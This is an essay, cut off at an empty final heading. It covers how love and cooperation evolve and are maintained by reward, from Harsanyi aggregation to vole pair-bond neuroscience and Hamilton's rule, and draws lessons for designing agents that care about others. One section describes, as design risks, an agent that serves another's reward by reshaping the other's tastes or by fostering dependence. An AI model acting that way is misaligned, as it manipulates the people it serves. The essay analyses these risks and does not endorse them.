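# Love and cooperation as evolved, reward-driven behaviour, and what follows for combining the reward functions of different agents

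## The question, and what reward, fitness and utility mean

Many animals form lasting attachments to a mate, to their young or to a partner they cooperate with, and find the company or welfare of these others rewarding. Biologists study how such attachments evolved, neuroscientists study how they work in the brain, and economists study what follows when people count one another's happiness as part of their own. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, see love and cooperation as a model for machines that care about people. Designing such machines raises the questions of how to combine an agent's own good with another's, and what happens when the other's good displaces all the agent's other motives.

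Two people deciding where to have dinner can get stuck if each says "whatever you want". *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a drawback of adopting each other's aims. People who do so can pool what they have and both get more of what they want, but if each waits for the other's preference, nobody decides. Between people this rarely lasts, because somebody gets hungry and names a restaurant, but a program has no hunger unless someone builds it in. One commenter suspected that people care only about each other's happiness, not about each other's utility functions as such, whereas a designer could build AI systems that do care about utility functions, and that this might be a concrete reason not to build them. Anyone who wants to build an agent that cares about others therefore has to specify what it should care about, and how much.

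### Three claims about love

People who argue about where love comes from often conflate three claims: that the capacity for love evolved, that reward builds and maintains it in each individual, and that the lover acts for the sake of the reward. Someone who accepts the first two can easily feel committed to the third, cynical claim. They might reason that because a mother's attachment to her child evolved and looking after the child feels good, she must be doing it for the good feeling.

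This doesn't follow, as eating shows. People have an appetite for food because ancestors who ate well left more descendants. The appetite raised their fitness, an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, which natural selection favours. Food also produces reward, the signal inside a learner, animal or artificial, that makes it more likely to repeat what it just did. A learner's reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each event produces, such as a lot for ripe fruit and none for gravel. So the appetite evolved, and reward maintains it. But a hungry person wants lunch. She isn't trying to spread her genes, and she usually isn't trying to obtain a signal in her brain either. A learned motive is what a trained animal or AI actually pursues, and it may differ from the reward that shaped it.

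The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* makes the same point about thirst. Even if the desire for water exists only because it helped propagate genes, it is still a desire for water, because the evolutionary cause of a desire does not determine what is desired. William James compared this to a steamship, which crosses the ocean by burning coal but does not sail in order to burn coal.

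The confusion involves two kinds of explanation that don't compete. An evolutionary explanation of hunger describes why, over many generations, members of a population with the trait outbred those without it. A mechanistic explanation describes what happens in one animal's nerves and learning when it smells food. Reward and fitness can diverge in practice, since a calorie-free sweetener produces reward but does nothing for fitness. Computer simulations can separate them by design. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, with mutations, learn to maximise it during their lives, and die of hunger or old age. The reward they learn from is separate from the number of offspring they leave.

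None of this proves that the hungry person wants food for its own sake. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, tried to prove it in 1726. He argued that nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone without already having an appetite for food, so the appetite comes first and the pleasure is a by-product. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in 1998 that a desire for pleasure could itself produce the appetite. That seems right, and hedonists, who hold that people ultimately want only pleasure, may even be partly right about why people eat. But Butler's argument still shows that "she does it for the pleasure" doesn't follow from "it gives her pleasure".

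Parental care is a harder case for the hedonist. Sober and Wilson compared two designs for a parent. In the first, the parent desires pleasure and gets it from looking after its young. Such a parent helps only while it believes that helping is the most pleasant thing it could be doing, so a wrong belief can end the care. In the second, the parent has an ultimate desire, one it has for its own sake, that the child should do well. Sober and Wilson judged the two designs equally available to natural selection and equal in the energy they need, but thought the direct desire more reliable because it depends on fewer steps that can fail. Other philosophers dispute this, and a comparison of designs on paper can't show which one animals have. It does show that a motive's having evolved is no reason to think it selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* adds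 that a parent with such a desire would be altruistic in the psychological sense but typically not in the biological sense, since helping its own young raises its own fitness.

The clearest treatment of reward is in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, by the philosopher Garson (2016). Garson argues that people can ultimately want anything, including another person's welfare, but that a desire with no link to pleasure soon dies out. Garson rejects the alternative view, that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe these will bring pleasure. Garson pictures the desires in one mind as a population, in which pleasure keeps some desires alive much as selection keeps some variants alive in a species. Even a desire that is never satisfied, such as one for world peace, can survive because imagining its satisfaction is pleasant. A father's wish that his daughter recover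 may therefore persist because of pleasure, even though the wish is entirely about her.

Garson's view would be wrong if pleasure and learning were separate effects of one cause, and Garson admits that dopamine might be such a cause. Kent Berridge and colleagues have shown in rats that wanting something and liking it can occur separately. This is less of a problem for the claim about reward than for Garson's claim about pleasure, because reward, as used above, is whatever signal drives learning, whether or not it is pleasant.

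Whether people ever act for another's sake can be studied by experiment. In one study, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch "Elaine", an actor on video, receive what looked like painful electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Students who had been led to believe that Elaine shared their values, which raised their empathy, tended to volunteer even when they were free to leave at once. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling bad could have left. In a later study, the team described the shocks as clearly painful, and high-empathy students then behaved like the rest, leaving when it was easy. Brunero recounts in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* that Sober and Wilson doubted such work could settle the matter, because one can always posit some further inner payoff, such as escaping guilt. The findings are also inconclusive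 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They fit best with a concern for others that is real but can give way when helping would clearly hurt.

### Four ways to combine

To say how much one agent cares about another, we have to distinguish its private welfare from its full utility. Private welfare is how well things go for the agent, leaving out its concern for others. Full utility covers everything the agent cares about, including other agents. A father who sits up all night with a sick child loses private welfare but may well gain full utility.

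The LessWrong post has one partner who slightly prefers burgers to Italian food and much prefers either to sandwiches at home, and another whose order is the reverse but who doesn't mind much. Call them Ruth and Sam, and suppose their private welfare looks like this:

| | Burgers | Italian | Sandwiches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Sam | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A third party could simply add the rows. The totals are 13, 14 and 8, so they eat Italian.

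Alternatively, each of them could add the other's private welfare to their own. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* writes this for any number of people as

u_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

where x_j is the private welfare of person j, u_i is what person i tries to maximise, and w_ij is the care weight, the number by which i multiplies j's welfare before adding it in. Each person's weight on themselves is 1. A weight of 0 on everyone else makes i completely selfish and a weight of 1 on everyone makes i completely altruistic; a mother might put ½ on each of her children and one ten-thousandth on a stranger. If Ruth and Sam each give the other a weight of 0.6, Ruth scores burgers at 11.8 and Italian at 12, Sam scores Italian at 10.4 and everything else lower, and they agree. At a weight of 0.2 Ruth still wants burgers.

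Mutual care of this kind can lead a family to choose differently from how a third party would choose for them. In an example from *A gentle primer on caring*, two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. The child would gain 10 and each parent would lose 9. The parents don't care about each other, but each gives the child's welfare a weight of 1. Each parent therefore comes out at +1 and the child at +10, so all three favour buying the toy, even though the family's total private welfare would fall by 8. They agree because the child's gain counts in all three people's totals, while each parent's loss counts only in that parent's own.

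Ruth could instead add Sam's full utility rather than his private welfare. She would then enjoy his enjoyment of her dinner as well as of his own, and each of the two sums would depend on the other.

Finally, an agent can drop its own reward and adopt the other's. If Ruth alone does this, they eat sandwiches and she gets 2 out of a possible 10. If both do it, Ruth insists on sandwiches and Sam on burgers, so they still disagree, with their original positions swapped.

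Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, studied a version of this for groups, called Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents together do the best they can for that player. Such players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interested players betray each other and both end up worse off. The paper also examines rules for turning everyone's preferences into a group decision. They proved that if people may rank the outcomes in any order, and the rule must never pick an outcome when everyone prefers another, the only rules a designer can get these altruists to carry out reliably are dictatorships, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. The same holds for two self-interested players, but not for three or more. It still holds for larger groups of altruists because all the others must protect each player, which creates obligations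 that conflict from one situation to the next. The result concerns this all-out form of altruism, and in a 2012 model by Kucuksenel, which they cite, more altruism tended to bring a group's spending on public goods closer to the efficient level.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the problem of units

A third party could combine people's welfares by adding them, multiplying them, or looking only at whoever is worst off. The standard argument for adding comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It assumes that each person and the third party choose consistently among gambles, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense, so that each can be described as maximising the average of some number, called their utility. It also assumes that the third party prefers one option to another whenever every individual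 does, which is called the Pareto condition. Under these assumptions, the third party's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Developers of language models face this third party's problem when they train a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers, on the judgments of many people. Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when those people disagree, training is no longer just estimation but also a way of aggregating preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem, adding the requirement that all users count equally, to justify the plain sum as the target. However, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that even an optimally trained linear reward model can score answer b above answer a when every person prefers a, which violates the condition Harsanyi started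 from.

The theorem does not settle what should be summed. Harsanyi's condition concerns people's preferences, which include preferences about the people they love, so the inputs are full utilities. In the toy example, the third party would have to buy the toy because everyone favours it. More generally, a child whom many people adore would count for more than a lonely one. *A gentle primer on caring* rejects the Pareto condition in such cases for this kind of reason.

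Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open, and here the trouble is worse. A utility of this sort only records a person's choices, and if one multiplies all of Sam's numbers by ten, not one of his choices changes. The third party's choice does:

| Scale for Sam's numbers | Burgers | Italian | Sandwiches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13 | 14 | 8 | Italian |
| Multiplied by 10 | 40 | 59 | 62 | Sandwiches |
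| Divided by 10 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 2.6 | Burgers |

Nothing about Ruth or Sam differs between the rows. Care weights have the same problem, because a weight of ½ means that Ruth would give up one unit of her own welfare for two of Sam's, which has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that the economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to ethics. His view seems too harsh if we can measure welfare independently of people's choices, and about right if we have only their choices.

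One remedy is to set each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. At dinner this gives Italian about 1.54 and each of the others 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of this method from axioms. One takes the best and worst from the options on offer, the other from every option conceivable in the setting. The choice can reverse the result, as in an example they borrow from the economist David Pearce. Under plan x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and doctors cure the fifth. If the scale covers only these two plans, x wins by four points to one, because losing a single toy takes each healthy child from 1 to 0. If the scale also includes plans under which one of the other four dies, losing a toy counts for almost nothing and y wins. Even the wider scale assumes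 that the gap between best and worst is the same size for everyone, which is a moral decision about how much each person's feelings count. Harsanyi thought that better factual information about people could replace some of that judgment. *A gentle primer on caring* suggests a few ways to get it, such as asking what trade people would accept before knowing which of them they would be.

### What "codependency" could mean for an agent

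Therapists and self-help writers use the word codependency for people who put others' needs before their own. For agents in general, it can mean a relation in which one agent has taken on another's motives so completely that it cannot judge, refuse or leave for reasons of its own. People who worry that an agent that fully optimises another's reward will become codependent in this sense may have any of four different failures in mind.

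The agent may have no preference of its own left. If Ruth and Sam each want only what the other wants, every dinner suits them equally well and neither has a reason to choose one. Philosophers of love have debated a milder form of this problem. Roger Scruton held that love begins when lovers overcome all distinction between their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* reports critics' objection that such a union destroys the autonomy of both and leaves neither able to care about the other for the other's sake. Marilyn Friedman answered by comparing the union to a federation, in which two people act together on many matters but remain separate agents. The rival view, that love is concern for another person for that person's own sake, is closer to a care weight because the lover remains a separate agent who can weigh the other's interests.

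A second danger is exploitation, where Ruth keeps her preferences but they stop making any difference. A commenter on *Taking into account another's preferences* imagined a couple in which one partner gives the other a weight of 50 and gets 0.01 in return. They agree about nearly everything because both are in effect maximising the same person's welfare. An observer would see no quarrel to suggest a problem, and the favoured partner need not intend any harm.

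An agent that serves another's reward can also raise its score by changing what the other likes. Ruth can please Sam by cooking what he likes or by teaching him to like whatever is quickest to cook. If her actions can change his tastes, the formula scores both in the same way. Parents face a milder version of this problem. A child who takes violin lessons may grow up very glad of them, but the same child without lessons may grow up not missing them, so the grown child's approval can't by itself settle whether to pay for lessons.

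Lastly, the agent may make the other dependent, so that Sam does worse without Ruth's attention or help. This can happen while Ruth's own motives stay intact. She might cook so well and so often that Sam forgets how, yet she could leave tomorrow without being worse off herself. We would not find Sam's dependence by examining only Ruth's motives.

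## Pair bonds in prairie voles

The prairie vole, a mouse-sized rodent of the North American grasslands, is the standard laboratory animal for research on attachment between adults. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, recounts how Sue Carter, Lowell Getz and colleagues trapped wild voles and kept catching prairie voles in pairs, often the same pairs again, while montane voles nearby usually turned up alone. The usual laboratory species, such as worms, fruit flies, zebrafish and mice, don't form lasting attachments as adults. Prairie voles also have a close relative, the meadow vole, that is promiscuous, so researchers can look for differences between the two species' brains, a comparison few other animals allow. Prairie vole mates share a nest and raise young together, and they prefer each other sexually but aren't exclusive, according to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition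 and expression of pair bonding*.

### The partner preference test

Most of the evidence comes from the partner preference test. A researcher houses a male and a female together for anywhere from a few hours to a week or more, then tethers the test animal's partner at one end of a three-chamber enclosure and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other. The test animal can visit either one or sit alone in the middle. For three hours the researcher records how long it huddles against each. An animal that huddles reliably longer with its partner than with the stranger has a partner preference.

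Females can form a preference for a male after six hours with him. Males take longer, and typically prefer a female after a day of mating with her but not after six hours together without mating. Researchers can therefore test whether a drug causes males to bond after six hours without mating, or prevents them from bonding after a day of mating. The preference survives at least two weeks of separation and weakens after four, according to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*.

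A fully bonded vole not only huddles with its partner but also attacks strangers, including ones it could mate with. To measure this, researchers put a stranger in the vole's cage for a few minutes and count lunges, bites and chases.

### What dopamine does

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that nerve cells release when an animal gets or expects a reward, among other occasions. Much of the research on bonding concerns its release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. In *A critical role for nucleus accumbens dopamine in partner-preference formation* (2003), Brandon Aragona and colleagues put haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, into the accumbens of male voles, and mating no longer gave them a partner preference. Apomorphine, which activates the receptors, gave males a preference without mating when put into the accumbens, but not when put into the caudate putamen,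 a neighbouring region.

Dopamine acts on two families of receptors, D1 and D2. Aragona, Liu and colleagues (2006), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine differentially mediates the formation and maintenance*, found that they work against each other. Males that had spent six hours with a female without mating formed a preference for her if a drug activated D2 receptors in one part of the accumbens, but not if D1 receptors were activated at the same time. D1 activation also prevented a preference after a full day of mating, although the treated males mated about as often as the others (5.4 bouts on average against 6.2). The drug seems to have disrupted what they learned about the female without reducing their interest in sex. The groups were small, with five to eleven animals each.

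Once a bond exists, D1 receptors appear to protect it. Males that had lived with a female for two weeks and made her pregnant had about 60 per cent more D1 receptors in the accumbens than males that had lived with their brothers. There were seven bonded males and six others, and two of the seven showed no increase. A single day with a female did not produce the increase. Bonded males stopped attacking unfamiliar females when Aragona and colleagues blocked their D1 receptors, but not when they blocked D2 receptors. The researchers propose that the extra D1 receptors keep a male from forming a second bond. They infer this from the attacks, which are direct evidence only that he rejects other females.

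An established preference is much less sensitive to dopamine drugs. Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, gave 16 bonded voles a D1 blocker or a D2 blocker, and with either drug the voles still chose to huddle with their partners. The D1 blocker did make voles less willing to work for company. They pressed a lever less often to reach another vole, whether partner or stranger, and made fewer attempts to climb a barrier to reach their partner. Dopamine seems to matter more for the effort to reach a partner than for staying with it, which fits the separation between wanting and liking that Berridge's group found in rats.

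Pierce and colleagues also recorded when dopamine is released. They gave eleven voles a fluorescent sensor in the accumbens and trained them to press one lever for access to their partner and another for access to a stranger. The voles pressed both about equally often, but pressing for the partner released more dopamine, and so did the opening of the partner's door. The difference was absent for the first two seconds after the vole went in, then returned when it sniffed or huddled with the other animal. Reaching the partner also released more dopamine than getting a food pellet. Only some of the voles huddled during these short visits, so the huddling result rests on very few animals. In male mandarin voles, *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens* reports more dopamine on sniffing a partner than on sniffing a stranger.

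These recordings are the most direct evidence that a vole's reward is specific to one individual, but they can't show that the extra dopamine causes the preference. After the voles had spent four weeks apart from their partners, their dopamine response no longer differed between partner and stranger, but they still huddled with their old partners more often than with strangers. Pierce and colleagues interpret this as the bond losing value without being forgotten, and note that they had no control for the passage of time.

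### Oxytocin, vasopressin and the missing receptor

Oxytocin, a hormone that triggers the release of milk, also acts as a messenger in the brain. *Nucleus accumbens oxytocin and dopamine interact to regulate pair bond formation* (Liu and Wang, 2003) summarises earlier experiments on female voles. Infusing oxytocin into the brain produced a partner preference without mating, and blocking its receptor prevented the preference that mating normally produces. In males, much of the work concerned vasopressin, which is chemically similar to oxytocin. Prairie voles have many vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system. When Lim and colleagues used a virus to increase the number of these receptors in male meadow voles, which are normally promiscuous, the animals formed attachments. *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* calls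 this result remarkable but adds that the mechanism does not seem to be general.

Results like these made oxytocin famous as the "love hormone". In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to produce three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week with a normal mate, males and females of all three lines preferred huddling with their partners over strangers about as much as ordinary voles did. Most also drove strangers off, although males of one line did so less clearly. Some mothers without the receptor nursed young to weaning, which mice without it cannot do, but as a group these vole mothers lost more litters than ordinary voles and their pups weighed less.

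The results of the drug experiments and the gene editing are compatible. Drugs act on an adult brain that developed with the receptor, while an animal that never had it may develop other mechanisms for the same behaviour. The drugs may also affect other receptors, since oxytocin and vasopressin can each bind to the other's. Berendzen and colleagues found no signs that vasopressin was compensating for the missing receptor, but could not exclude subtler changes. Devanand Manoli, who helped to lead the work, told The Scientist (*Monogamous Rodents Don't Need "Love Molecule" To Pair Up*) that it was perhaps unsurprising for a species to have several mechanisms for something its survival depends on.

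Froemke argues that the experiment did not show that the receptor is unnecessary for social bonding, because a three-hour test of huddling measures only one or two aspects of a bond. He also points to a follow-up by the same group, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, in which normal voles preferred their partner after six hours together and voles without the receptor did not. The journal eLife judged the evidence in that paper solid but wanted larger samples.

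Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, did not find the delay in females. Ten females without the receptor preferred their partners after six hours about as strongly as eight normal ones did. After five days with a mate, all ten normal males preferred her, but of the nine males without the receptor, five preferred their mate, three strongly preferred a stranger and one fell in between. Lacking the receptor also made females less sociable when they first met a male, and males more sociable when they first met a female. Long and colleagues suggest that oxytocin helps a female accept a mate and makes a male less likely to stray, and that it may speed up bonding without being necessary for it. The suggestion about straying rests on only three males that preferred a stranger, so it needs to be replicated.

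Friendship seems to depend on the oxytocin receptor more than mating does. In 2025, Annaliese Beery's team housed voles that lacked the receptor with a same-sex companion from weaning to adulthood. The Transmitter reports in *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that these voles were slow to make friends and soon lost track of their friends in a group. They also pressed a lever about as often for a stranger as for their friend. Beery concludes that oxytocin supports particular relationships rather than sociability in general. Zoe Donaldson, whose laboratory made the dopamine recordings, warned that nobody knows how much the brain compensates for the missing receptor as it develops.

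Oxytocin affects how quickly a prairie vole forms an attachment and how strongly it prefers one companion to others, and these effects differ between males and females. In mates, some other mechanism can evidently produce most of the bond, but researchers have not yet identified it.

### Losing the partner

*On the nature of grief* describes an experiment in which Oliver Bosch and colleagues separated male voles from either a female partner or a brother. Only the males that had lost their partner produced more of the stress hormone corticosterone, developed larger adrenal glands and became more passive under stress. Researchers usually measure passivity by putting an animal in water and timing how long it floats rather than struggles. Three to five days of separation were enough to increase floating. Floating might also be a sensible way to save energy, so it is weak evidence of anything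 like sorrow.

Part of the mechanism is in place before the partners are separated. Bonding alone raised the activity of the gene for corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a messenger that sets off the body's stress response, in one brain region. Separation then reduces oxytocin signalling in the accumbens. According to *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin*, separated males floated less if researchers blocked a CRF receptor or infused oxytocin into the accumbens. When researchers reduced the number of oxytocin receptors there, males floated more even while they still lived with their partners.

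*Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding* found that male voles still preferred their partners after a long separation, although the changes in gene activity that come with bonding had faded. After four weeks apart, however, a vole can form a new bond that displaces the old one.

### The comparison with addiction

Many people have compared love to addiction, and studies of voles provide some support. Bonding and addictive drugs both act on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. A bonded vole works to reach its partner, and its brain changes over weeks of living together. When the partner is taken away, the vole becomes stressed and passive, which looks rather like withdrawal.

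The shared brain region is the weakest evidence that love is an addiction. Food and unfamiliar voles also release dopamine in the accumbens, so the same argument would make eating an addiction. Withdrawal is better evidence, but an addict who takes a drug mainly to stop feeling bad should lose interest once the bad feeling goes. Bosch's team blocked CRF receptors during separation, which ended the voles' passivity but left their partner preference intact. At least over a few days, relief from distress doesn't seem to be what keeps a vole attached.

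Addiction also usually means carrying on despite harm, and none of these experiments made the partner harmful. A mate shares the nest and helps to raise the pups, which is presumably why selection favoured a brain that finds a mate rewarding. A drug, like a calorie-free sweetener, produces the reward without the benefit. It seems fairer to say that drugs exploit a system that bonding uses than to call bonding a kind of addiction. Finding out whether some human relationships resemble addiction more closely would require studying dependence in people rather than voles.

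### What the vole's reward depends on

There is good evidence that reward builds the bond. Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens around the time of mating prevents a partner preference from forming, and mimicking dopamine there can produce one without mating. There is less evidence that reward also maintains the bond. Dopamine blockers don't remove an established preference, and in the voles that had been apart for four weeks, the preference remained after the extra dopamine had disappeared. Dopamine also affects aggression and reactions to novelty, so a dopamine drug can change behaviour without changing how rewarding the partner is.

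The reward depends on which animal is present and on touching it. None of these experiments varied how well the partner was doing while keeping it present, so they provide no evidence that a vole gets more reward when its partner thrives. The partner is tethered during the preference test, and the score does not reflect whether it minds. The experiments measured something closer to a strong preference for one individual's company than to a care weight. Such a preference can benefit the partner a lot, since a vole that stays close also shares warmth and defends the nest. But an agent with only this preference would want its partner nearby even when the partner would do better elsewhere.

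Not much of the detail transfers to people. The role of vasopressin differs even between species of vole, and the role of oxytocin differs between the sexes of one species. Researchers can't put these drugs into particular regions of healthy people's brains, so the human evidence is mostly correlational. *The Prairie Vole Model of Pair-Bonding and Its Sensitivity to Addictive Substances* cites imaging work that links dopamine receptors in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, with how attached people say they are. Human attachment probably also draws on reward learning. But people also make promises and talk about what they want from each other. They can hope that a former partner is happy even if they will never see that person again, and nothing in the partner preference test corresponds to that hope.

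## Parents and offspring

A vole and its mate are usually unrelated, and each affects the other's fitness mainly through the young they raise together. A mother shares genes with her young, so biologists can estimate how much care selection should favour. No animal works out its own fitness, so something else must make a mother provide this care, and neuroscientists can study what it is.

### Hamilton's rule

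In 1964 the biologist William D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a gene for a social behaviour spreads when

rb > c

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a gene in one animal is also in the other because both got it from a recent common ancestor. It is ½ between parent and child and between full siblings, ¼ between half-siblings and ⅛ between first cousins. Suppose that helping costs an animal one offspring and gives its full sister three more. Then rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the helping spreads. For a half-sister rb is only 0.75, and it doesn't.

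Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, estimated all three terms in wild squirrels in the Yukon, which live alone and defend their territories. In 19 years and 2,230 litters they found five nursing females that had adopted another female's pup. An extra pup lowers the chance that each of the mother's own young survives to the next spring. The cost c is that loss added up over her litter and then halved, because she shares half her genes with each of them. The benefit b is the orphan's chance of surviving in its new litter. Their published figures imply these values for four of the females:

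| Her own litter | Relatedness to orphan (r) | b | rb | c | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None left | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.044 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 pups | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.035 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 3 pups | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.053 | No |
| 4 pups | 0.368 | 0.21 | 0.078 | 0.070 | Yes |

All five adopters were related to the orphans they adopted, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred, given which females were nursing nearby. In another 29 cases a mother died and a nursing neighbour was available, but nobody adopted. Only two of those neighbourhoods included a relative, and for both of these females c would have exceeded rb. The link with kinship is convincing. The evidence that females adopt only when rb exceeds c is weaker, because in two of the five adoptions the difference is only 0.0002, far less than the likely error in the estimates.

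The rule also fits data on long-tailed tits. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, birds that helped at another pair's nest were less likely to survive, which reduced their expected genetic contribution by about 0.029. By the paper's figures, the gain from the extra surviving chicks was about 0.047, even though helpers' average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that field studies of this kind don't really test the rule, because costs and benefits can be defined in more than one way, and under one definition the rule can fail. In its most general form, the rule covers all natural selection, even where r is zero, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* acknowledges that people can reasonably dispute what such an abstract result explains. The simple version is still a useful guide to which kinds of help are likely to evolve.

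The rule doesn't describe a squirrel's motives, even though relatedness looks a lot like a care weight. In earlier experiments that moved pups between nests, a mother's own young and unrelated foster young grew equally fast, so she apparently doesn't weight the pups in her nest by relatedness. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that she identifies an orphan as kin because she had recognised its mother as kin, though nobody had tested this. A designer could instead put relatedness directly into an agent's reward, as some simulations do.

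### Where parent and child disagree

The biologist Robert Trivers saw that the same reasoning implies a conflict between parents and children. *Troubled sleep* (Haig, 2014) sets out the algebra. If another week of milk benefits a child by b, it also harms the mother's other offspring, including those not yet born, by c. The mother is equally related to all her young, so she gains by giving the milk only if b is greater than c. A gene in the child has only a chance r of being in a brother or sister, so the child gains if b is greater than rc. For full siblings r is ½, so the child gains from demanding milk until the harm is twice the benefit, past the point where the mother does best to stop.

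With b = 3 and c = 4, they disagree. Weighted by relatedness, the mother compares a gain of 1.5 with a loss of 2 and should stop. The child compares a gain of 3 with a loss of 2 and should insist. Keeping b at 3 and changing the cost gives:

| c | Mother (½b against ½c) | Child (b against ½c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 against 1: give | 3 against 1: take | They agree |
| 4 | 1.5 against 2: stop | 3 against 2: demand | They disagree |
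| 7 | 1.5 against 3.5: stop | 3 against 3.5: stop | They agree |

As a child learns to feed itself, milk benefits it less, but nursing still delays the birth of siblings. A family therefore tends to move down the table over time, with mother and child disagreeing in the middle. If the later young will have a different father, r falls to ¼ and the child gains by demanding milk until the cost is four times the benefit, so it would still demand it at c = 7.

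The mother in this model refuses one child because she has others, or will have, not because she lacks love. A mother whose only motive was to satisfy the child in front of her would keep giving at b = 3 and c = 4, and would leave fewer surviving offspring than a mother who could refuse. Even in a bond this close, parent and child have distinct interests, and selection favours a parent that continues to act on her own. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to have maternal instincts, but in a real mother these would include an instinct to stop giving.

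Haig's example is babies who wake at night. Frequent night nursing suppresses ovulation and delays the next baby, so Haig, reviving a hypothesis of Blurton Jones and da Costa, argues that waking to suckle evolved partly because it delayed the birth of a rival sibling. The baby need not intend this. In rural Senegal, 16 per cent of children died in their second year if a sibling was born during it, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Haig also points to genes that act differently depending on which parent they came from. Babies who lack one cluster of these genes from their father (Prader-Willi syndrome) suck feebly and sleep a lot, while babies who lack the mother's copy (Angelman syndrome) wake often. This fits the theory, because a mother's later children may have a different father, so the genes a baby inherits from its father benefit less from those children. But both syndromes disrupt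 development in many other ways, and families with closely spaced births may differ in more than spacing, so the hypothesis is plausible but not established.

Evidence from other animals is patchy. *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels* did not find that rat mothers avoided their pups more or became more stressed during weaning. According to *The costs of extra‐pair behaviours in birds*, researchers have intensively studied whether chicks beg harder when they are less closely related to their nestmates, but have rarely shown this within a species. There is better evidence that competition between siblings affects begging. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* accepts a finding by Caro and colleagues that begging reflects a chick's real need less well in species where chicks have more siblings, but rejects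 their claim that closer relatedness makes begging more honest.

### Pups against cocaine

Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups. *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli* (Mattson, 2001) measured how strong this reward is by comparing it with cocaine. Mothers learned to associate one chamber with three pups and another with an injection of cocaine, and then chose where to spend their time. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pups' chamber, while those tested on days 10 and 16 preferred the cocaine chamber.

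In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical substrates contributing to motivation in the postpartum female rat*, Seip offered mothers a choice between cocaine and a salt-water injection. They preferred cocaine about equally strongly throughout the weeks after birth, so the pups had evidently become less attractive, rather than cocaine more attractive. Virgin females that had spent a short time with young pups also came to prefer a chamber associated with the pups, so giving birth isn't necessary for the attraction.

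Whether mothers prefer pups to cocaine depends on the dose and the day of testing, although people often summarise these experiments by saying that pups are more rewarding. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, chose a low dose at which some mothers would prefer the pups and others the cocaine. For four days, each mother spent an hour in one chamber with her eight pups, after two hours away from them, and half an hour in another chamber after a cocaine injection. On day 8, she could move about freely for an hour with neither pups nor drug present.

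Just before this test, the researchers temporarily silenced one of three neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. With the infralimbic area silenced, seven of nine mothers preferred the cocaine chamber and none preferred the pups' chamber. With the prelimbic area silenced, five of seven preferred the pups' chamber and none preferred the cocaine chamber. Yet neither treatment changed how much mothers preferred a chamber associated with pups, or one associated with cocaine, to a chamber associated with neither. So a mother can find her pups as rewarding as before and still choose something else, because resolving a conflict between rewards depends partly on a separate mechanism. Silencing the infralimbic area also disrupted care. None of seven mothers returned all her scattered pups to the nest, and three returned none.

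### The circuit for care

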